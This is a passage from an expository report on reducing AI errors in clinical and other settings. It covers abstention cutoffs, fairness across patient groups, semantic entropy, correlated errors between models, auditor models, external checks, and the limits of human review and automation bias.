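Yu and colleagues drew the calibration and checking patients from the same pool, so the exchangeability assumption held. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, studied abstention when the new cases are different. They measured accuracy as the system abstained on more and more images, without using a guaranteed cutoff.

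The task was to tell abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. Five neural networks each estimated the probability of an abnormality, and the system took the average, p. Its uncertainty was the entropy

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the system is certain. The system abstained on the images with the highest entropy.

When the researchers divided the images at random between training and testing, the system got 96.6% of the test images right and made no errors in the quarter of answers it was most confident about. They then trained it on 837 images of one resolution and tested it on 5,909 images of other resolutions. Accuracy fell to 68.3%, and 14.8% of the answers in the most confident quarter were wrong. Some of the drop may be due to the much smaller training set, and images of different resolutions may also differ in other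 ways, such as the device used or the part of the body shown. Whatever the cause, a guarantee based on the first set of images would not have covered the second.

Abstention still raised accuracy on the unfamiliar images:

| Coverage | Images answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0.683 |
| 75% | 4,432 | 0.727 |
| 50% | 2,954 | 0.775 |
| 25% | 1,477 | 0.852 |

At 25% coverage, most of the remaining errors were abnormal images that the system called normal, which the accuracy figures do not show. Specificity (the share of normal images that the system called normal) was 0.985, but sensitivity (the share of abnormal images that it called abnormal) was only 0.611. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 525 of the 1,477 images were abnormal, and that the system missed about 204 of them and raised about 14 false alarms.

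By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the images the system confidently called normal were abnormal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention reliably picks out the images that are confidently normal. About 96% of the system's confident findings of an abnormality were right. A clinic could reasonably use those findings to move patients up the queue, but it shouldn't let the system clear anyone. To avoid being misled by an overall error rate, a tester can run the whole procedure separately for each answer the system gives, with a stricter limit for "normal". Each answer then needs enough calibration cases of its own.

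Rescaling the probabilities with some of the new images reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036, but it didn't make the system any better at telling abnormal images from normal ones. After a shift like this, a hospital has to collect new calibration cases and choose the cutoff again, and the system may then be able to answer far fewer cases.

In the same paper's test of the method on larynx images from 73 patients, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 100% in the most confident quarter. That quarter contains only about 18 patients, so the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.

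### Groups that abstention makes worse off

A cutoff can lower the overall error rate while raising it for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) seems to have been the first paper to demonstrate this. The study used five datasets of images or text in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs often show a chest tube, because that is the treatment. A model can learn to rely on the tube, and it then tends to fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

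Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models abstained more, but accuracy in the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, did not always rise. It fell in a task about hair colour in photographs. In three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some cutoffs and fell at others. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered half the cases, but accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

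A cutoff can lower accuracy for one group of patients if the model's confident errors are concentrated in that group. Imagine 100 patients with fluid but no tube. The model is right about 50 of them and wrong about 50, so its accuracy is 50%. It has high confidence in 10 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. If the cutoff accepts only those 40 answers, accuracy for the group falls to 25%. Average accuracy across all patients can still improve if the group is a small part of the whole.

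Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse for the worst group, so that group's greater difficulty didn't fully explain the harm. Abstention did help every group when the researchers used a training method that made accuracy similar across groups from the start. That method requires knowing each training example's group, which hospitals' records may not show.

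Another remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using three small language models that answered multiple-choice questions. With a single cutoff, a moderate change in the mix of groups pushed errors above the limit in up to 47% of trials. With a cutoff for each group and a correction for the number of groups, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on the easier question set, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, the method either led to no answers at all or still left some excess errors.

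Small groups are the main obstacle. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases, and even 30 accepted cases without an error show only that the error rate is below about 9.5%, before any correction for testing several groups. To show that the rate is below 1% in each of ten groups at once, a hospital would need about 530 accepted cases without an error in every group. The hospital also has to choose the groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that most abstention methods check fairness only for broad groups and overlook differences between smaller ones. If a hospital can't collect enough cases for a group it has reason to worry about, such as young children, the safest course is to have the system abstain on every case in that group.

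### Training the model to abstain instead

The approaches described so far make the decision whether to answer outside the model. Developers can instead train the model to decline, and models trained this way often do better in published comparisons. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined where this advantage comes from.

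They compared the two approaches at the same coverage, c, starting from the same model. If r₀ is the starting model's error rate with no abstention, the selective risk is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

G_ans measures how much training improved the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training made right, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures how well the trained model abstains. It is the share of declined questions that the model got wrong before training.

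For example, if a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong before training and afterwards declines 300, including 240 it had got wrong, G_dis is 80%. Of the 700 remaining answers, 160 are wrong, or 22.9%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those answers, G_ans is 5% and the error rate falls to 17.9%. The lower error rate makes the model look better at abstaining, even though it chose which questions to decline no better than in the first case.

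Zhang and colleagues found much the same in practice. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Models trained with TruthRL, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, had an average G_dis of 84.3%. For models without this training, a cutoff on token probabilities reached 59.5%, but a cutoff on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a G_ans of about 5 percentage points.

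The researchers therefore trained the same models only to answer correctly, and afterwards added a cutoff on the score from a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal values and predicts whether the answer is right. When each method answered the same share of questions, this approach's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention-training methods. The lead over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

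A hospital can also adjust an external cutoff, which matters more to it than a point or two of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. A hospital can still calculate a bound for a model like this, and the bound needs no correction because there is only one setting to test. If the bound is too high, the hospital can add a cutoff that withholds more answers, but if the model abstains too often, the hospital can't recover the missing answers.

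These experiments covered short factual questions and fairly small models, so they don't show how the approaches would compare in a leading commercial model. A hospital that buys such a model gets whatever abstention the developer trained into it and usually can't attach a probe, though it can still use semantic entropy. The hospital should choose the cutoff again after every update, because training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, and the probe kept working because the researchers refitted it to the new model.

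## Checking answers with evidence from outside the model

A confidence cutoff can't stop a wrong answer that scores above it. To catch one, a hospital has to compare the answer with another source, such as a second model's answer, a reference table or a test result. That source is most useful if it is wrong on different cases from the model. Asking the same model again is the least independent check, and running a test that somebody else wrote is among the most independent.

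### Asking the same model again

In self-verification, the model receives its own answer and has to judge whether it is correct. Phalod had models reply "True" or "False" and used this score:

c = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

A model that rechecks its own answer can catch a slip, such as a skipped step in a calculation. But it still has the same knowledge, so if it has learned something false, it will probably approve an answer based on that error.

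Phalod compared this score with the average probability of the answer's tokens, using multiple-choice questions and five open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The large gain described earlier, on science questions, was the best of the five. Two other models gained about 0.21 in AUROC. The remaining two gained little or nothing, but they got only 28% of the questions right, which is barely better than guessing. On questions about common misconceptions, only the best model clearly gained. The smallest model's AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions differ in several ways, so the results don't prove that misconceptions are harder for a model to detect.

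Part of the gain also came from comparing self-verification with a weak baseline. Adding up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, instead of averaging them, gives another score that needs no second request to the model. On the misconception questions, this summed score let the best model answer 11.8% of the questions at a 10% error rate, while self-verification let it answer 0.3%. On the science questions, self-verification did better, at 46% against 33%. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods sometimes choose different answers. Self-verification therefore seems worth trying when a model is already fairly good at the task and most of its errors are slips, but a tester should try the summed score first if the vendor releases token probabilities.

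### Comparing repeated samples

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement in meaning that Zhang and colleagues used for one of their cutoffs, in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues developed it in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The tester samples K answers, and a language program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If group k contains a share p_k of the answers, then

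H = −Σ p_k · log p_k.

Dividing H by log K gives a score from 0 to 1. Suppose six of ten answers have one meaning, three have another and one has a third. H is then 0.90 with natural logarithms, and the score is 0.39. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the score is 0.

Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, detects errors that Yang and colleagues describe as confabulations, which are only some of a model's hallucinations. A confabulating model makes up a different answer each time, so the samples disagree. Like other measures of agreement, semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes, the score depends only on the model's own output probabilities.

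Later tests of the method gave conflicting results. It did well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 on its own set of questions. *BEACON* promotes a rival method, so its figure may understate how well this one works. The results may also differ because the model repeats more of its errors on some sets of questions than on others.

The method can also check one statement at a time, which suits long documents. *Reliability Scales Inversely* samples 25 responses to the same prompt and records whether each supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. A reviewer could then start with the statements on which the samples disagree most, although generating 25 samples of a long report may be expensive.

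### Asking a second model

If a second model agrees with the first, the answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how often the two make the same errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the questions. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 6%.

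| | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The first model's error rate was 10%. Accepting only the answers on which both models agree lowers the error rate among accepted answers to 1.2% in the first case but only to 6.5% in the second. The models also agree more often in the second case, so the hospital could easily mistake the weaker check for the better one.

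The second column is close to what researchers have measured. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which response was better in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, which is 7.7 times the rate for independent errors. Two of these models would therefore both be wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with 0.7% if their errors were independent. The rate could differ for medical questions, because answering them is a different task from comparing two responses.

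If two models both answer a question wrongly but give different answers, the disagreement would alert a reviewer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same error, using public results for 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. Kim and colleagues also had strong models mark weaker models' answers, and the strong models gave too much credit because they accepted the errors they shared.

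The most favourable evidence comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which required four models from different families to agree. The four never gave the same wrong answer on the 530 maths problems, but they did on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of those six answers were right but in a format that the marking program didn't recognise. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. A hospital that can afford four models may do well on problems like these, but comparing their answers won't reveal the errors that all four share.

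Taking a majority vote is a weaker way to use several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the others.

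Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent models a group is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main group had ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each) and a correlation of 0.206, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five. This figure describes how much evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

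### Choosing the second model

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for models from the same company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more shared errors between models from the same company, but in their study a Google model and a model from Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Neither company had publicly stated any direct connection between these models.

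A weaker model may be more independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and small open ones was only 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' main test. If two models have error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong is

p·q + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

The leading models were wrong on about 11% of the pairs and the small ones on about 34%, so both would be wrong on about 4.8%. A small model would therefore disagree with 57% of a leading model's errors. But the two would disagree on about 35% of all pairs, and the small model would be wrong in more than four-fifths of those disagreements. Two of the three leading models from different companies would disagree on only about 6% of pairs, and each would catch about 36% of the other's errors. The small model is the better check only if the hospital can review far more cases.

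Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to shortlist partners without any marked answers. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, much as a zip program does. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. With C for compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

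(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Tieman and Markou then removed the part of this distance that came only from which characters the texts contained. Across ten unrelated sets of questions, the most distant pairs of models shared about half as many wrong answers as the closest pairs, after a correction for chance. Pairs whose responses differed more in meaning did not show this drop in shared errors. The overall association was modest, and the study didn't test whether choosing distant models makes a combined system more reliable. A hospital that has test cases with known answers can run both models on them and count the shared errors directly.

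### Training a program to predict errors

A developer can also train a separate program, often called an auditor, on past cases that record both the model's result and the right answer. The auditor learns which kinds of case the model tends to get wrong, so it can flag an error that the model repeats every time, if the auditor's training data includes similar errors. It is likely to miss new kinds of error, and it can become outdated when the patients or the model change.

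In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied auditor models using emergency care records from two hospitals, Vanderbilt and Beth Israel Deaconess. An AI system predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The auditor models hid predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain.

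Brown and colleagues took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how those clinicians would respond to the AI. No clinician saw these predictions. The simulated clinicians ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. They accepted all other predictions for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For the remaining patients, they accepted such predictions 20% of the time.

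The table gives the AUROC for predicting what happened to the patients, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

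Discharge was the only stage at which hiding some of the AI's predictions worked better than showing them all. Clinicians were more accurate than the AI at that stage, but the auditor improved on their own decisions at only one of the two hospitals. At triage, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions lost part of the benefit. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its staff or the AI is more accurate on a task before it adds an auditor.

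The results changed little when Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate, but real clinicians may not follow such rules. They might, for example, come to trust every prediction that the auditor lets through. The auditors also learned from the AI's results on its own training patients, and an AI system usually makes fewer errors on those patients than on new ones.

### Looking the answer up

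A lookup compares the answer with a source that the model didn't write, such as a drug handbook or a database of statutes. It can catch a factual error even if the model repeats it every time or other models make it too. A program can easily check whether a cited source exists, but checking whether the source supports the claim is harder because that requires reading it.

In law, checking that a source supports the claim matters far more than checking that it exists, although invented cases in court filings have attracted attention. Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions in the models' written answers and found that only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% cited a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% cited a provision that didn't exist, so checking only for existence would have caught only about 3% of the bad citations. The share of correct citations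 ranged from 23.1% for the worst model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 judged all the citations, including its own, but people who checked a sample agreed with its verdicts on 91% of the answers.

These models worked from memory. Commercial legal research tools first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them, which should reduce the problem. Magesh and colleagues, cited by Manrique and colleagues, found that tools including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research still gave wrong answers 17–33% of the time. Some vendors had marketed their tools as free of hallucinations. The tools have probably changed since then, and the Colombian results can't be used to update these figures because those models had no access to sources. A law firm should test its own tool by opening the sources cited in a sample of answers and recording whether each source supports the claim.

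Automating the check against a source can bring the original weakness back. If the same model reads the source, it may misread it in the same way. A program that needs less computing power might instead convert the answer and the source into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measure how close they are. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) found that this separated sound answers from false ones perfectly on one dataset but wrongly flagged every sound answer on another. The method works when a model invents unrelated material, but a plausible error can be very close to the truth. For example, "give 40 mg daily" and "give 400 mg daily" share a subject and almost all their words.

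Even a careful reader can't detect an error in the source itself, or tell from an old statute that a newer one has replaced it. Choosing the source therefore needs as much care as checking the answer against it.

### Running a test or checking a proof

Some answers can be tested mechanically. A programmer can run a program on inputs with known outputs, and a scheduler can have software check a staff rota against every rule on working hours. For a formal proof, someone first states the required property in a precise language. The model writes the proof, and a small, separate program checks each step against fixed rules.

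A test covers only the inputs somebody tries, while a proof covers every input its statement describes. Both can miss an error if the requirement itself is wrong. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate a child's dose at 10 mg per kilogram. A child who weighs 20 kg (44 pounds) should get 200 mg, but if the program receives the weight in pounds and treats it as kilograms, it gives 440 mg. A test written by the same model might also expect 440 mg, so the program would pass. A proof that the dose never exceeds ten times the number entered would also be valid, because the statement doesn't mention units. Someone who understands the task should therefore write the requirement and the expected results, preferably before seeing the model's work.

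### Which tasks have a cheap check

Many routine tasks have a check that costs little and doesn't depend on the model, but each one lets some errors through.

| Task | Cheap check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | Tests by another author | Faults on untested inputs |
| Copying figures from invoices | Comparison with the printed totals | Mistakes that cancel out |
| Citing a statute | Lookup in an official database | A real statute that doesn't support the claim |
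| Planning a staff rota | Software that checks each rule | A rule that nobody wrote down |
| Summarising a patient's history | Search for each statement in the record | Important facts that the summary leaves out |

Other tasks have no such check when the decision has to be made. When a hospital discharges a patient, nobody can look up whether the patient will return within 30 days. A biopsy can settle whether a tumour is malignant, but it is too invasive to perform on every patient who has a scan. In screening job applicants, people may not agree on what a right answer is. The model's ability to flag its own errors matters much more in such work, because the alternatives are review by a person, who can also make errors, or no check.

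A hospital can measure how much it still needs the model's flags by running every available check on the errors from its own test. Suppose the test found 200 errors in drug recommendations. A table of maximum doses catches 120 and a database of drug interactions catches 60, but 40 of these errors are caught by both, so together the checks catch 140. Someone with clinical knowledge should then read the 60 errors that neither check caught to see how many could seriously harm a patient.

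## Having people review every output

When there is no easy way to check outputs, or the available checks miss too many errors, the usual remedy is to have a person approve every output before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the reviewer notices and corrects wrong answers without changing right ones.

### Catch rate and overturn rate

The catch rate, c, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. The overturn rate, o, is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, the error rate after review is

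e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e·c is greater than (1 − e)·o.

The earlier costing example assumed that reviewers catch 90% of errors and never overturn a correct output. With 200 errors in 10,000 cases, they correct 180. If they also overturn 2% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they add 196 errors, and the hospital ends up with 216 errors instead of the 200 it would have had without review. A small overturn rate does more damage as the system improves, because there are more correct outputs to overturn and fewer errors to catch.

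Neither rate measures harm. A reviewer who catches every tenfold overdose but also overturns a few harmless choices of painkiller may be well worth paying for, even if the total number of errors rises.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

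Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept their answer 64.6% of the time.

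That figure leaves out the cases in which both were wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31. In the other 44, they started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. Their catch rate was therefore 31 out of 92, or 34%. CORA was right in the remaining 644 decisions, but the physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of them, an overturn rate of about 10%.

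The physicians made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA's help. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have made 92. This comparison may overstate CORA's accuracy, since the questions came from public tests that could have been in the underlying model's training data. On open-ended questions written from newer case reports, a version of CORA built on the same model family got only 62.2% right, and a physician's review would probably be more useful there.

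*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, describes an older study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians did better. They accepted a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

| Task | Reviewers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% |
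| Rating mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% |
| Rating mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 46% |
| Answering dermatology questions | Dermatology physicians | 34% |
| Reading electrocardiograms | Clinicians | about 75% |

These rates come from different tasks, and a wrong answer is easier to recognise in some than in others, so the rates are a poor guide to what a particular hospital's reviewers would catch. But all of them are below the 90% in the costing example, most far below. At a catch rate of 34%, reviewing all 10,000 cases in that example would leave 132 errors instead of 20.

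Wrong AI advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved on their own.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a randomised trial. Pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after the AI's help in only 32 assessments. In 12 of those, the pathologist had adopted an AI error under the trial's strict definition, or one harmful adoption for every ten wrong predictions. Pathologists didn't necessarily catch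 the other 108 errors, because the trial doesn't count a pathologist as harmed if they would have made the same mistake unaided. The total is also low in large part because the AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time, whereas Dratsch and colleagues set 30% of the later suggestions in their study to be wrong.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who isn't sure whether an output is right can refer it to a colleague, but this safeguard fails if the output itself makes the reviewer feel sure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five online experiments with 3,132 participants.

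Everyone answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that are largely missing from online text so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. When advice is usually right, it's hard to tell whether people who follow it are delegating sensibly or accepting it carelessly. Here the advice was so often wrong that accepting it could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

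In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the share fell from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments varied whether participants had money at stake:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
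|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the fourth experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, as reviewers see an AI system's output, and the effect was just as large.

With no money at stake, overall accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right without it. They were also much more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it in the one experiment that measured confidence.

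Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Those with AI asked it for help somewhat less often, and their accuracy rose from 7–11% to 14–17%, still well below the 27–33% that people without AI achieved for the same payments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined, but the effect was small and similar with and without AI.

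Being less cautious also cost people with AI money. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, people should answer only if they are at least 50% sure. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of questions right, declined to answer 41% and got 32% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 50 cents per 100 questions. People with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, a loss of about $6 per 100.

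The study's design can't show how often people would go wrong in ordinary use. Most AI advice is right much more often than the advice in this study, and when advice is right, a person who answers instead of declining is usually better off. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The participants were volunteers who were paid small sums to answer film trivia and had no professional duty to check anything. The researchers also didn't record whether those who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere. For hospitals, the study supports a narrower conclusion that a person's failure to object is weak evidence that an answer is right.

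### Are people and AI better together?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation,

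with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Combinations gained over the better partner when the people were more accurate than the AI, and lost when the AI was more accurate.

The same researchers have since built a self-updating version, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. But they fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

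AI agents searched for and selected the papers for the new analysis and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one job. Still, two analyses of sets of studies that barely overlap agree, and the dermatology experiment followed the same pattern, with physicians scoring 71%, physicians with CORA 83% and CORA alone 87.5%.

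If the AI is less accurate than a hospital's staff, they may be able to improve on its work, but then it's less clear why the hospital wants its answers. When the AI is more accurate than the staff, their review may make its results worse on average. These averages don't settle whether to review high-stakes work, because they count a fatal error the same as a trivial one. A hospital may accept a slightly worse average to avoid the fatal errors.

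In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss some errors because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed advice that moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25%. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38. The 7% rate of harmful changes (38 of 560) understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

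Time pressure did not change that 7% rate, but the resulting estimates seemed further from the truth, though there was too little data for more than a simple comparison. A hospital might therefore see no increase in errors on a busy day and miss that they were becoming more serious.

Attention is limited even without a deadline. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. A nurse with four tasks will reasonably give the least attention to the one that has never gone wrong.

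Rare errors are especially hard for reviewers to catch. If a system is wrong once in 200 outputs, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5% of the time, and may go days without any sign that checking matters. Experiments with simulated baggage screening have found that people miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts a system's error rate from 2% to 1%, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is 0.4% both before and after the upgrade.

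A reviewer may also have nothing to compare the output with. A pathologist can check it against the slide, but someone who approves a summary of a 300-page medical record without opening the record can judge only whether the summary sounds plausible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers are therefore most likely to defer when the work has no other check.

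Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that review depends on. A radiologist who mostly approves drafts gets less practice at reading scans from scratch. There is less evidence for this than for the other causes, although some observational evidence suggests that endoscopists who had worked with AI lost skill. Reviewers could also gain skill if the AI's corrections teach them something.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

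In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they are all flawed because they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. He also thought the policies could do harm, because requiring a person to have the final say makes it easier to approve a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the employee who signed off on them.

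Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could review both before the system went into use.

One objection is that Green asks too much of reviewers. Reviewers who catch 75% of errors are unreliable, but they still remove most of the errors if the overturn rate is low. However, other experiments found catch rates of 20% or 34%, so a hospital can't assume its reviewers will catch 75%. The evidence Green asks for would show the hospital its actual rate.

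Others defend human oversight for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. A patient may want a person who can explain a decision, hear an objection and take responsibility, and staff need someone with the authority to switch off a failing system. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify counting a reviewer as a safety check. A reviewer who approves 300 outputs a day may not serve these purposes well either.

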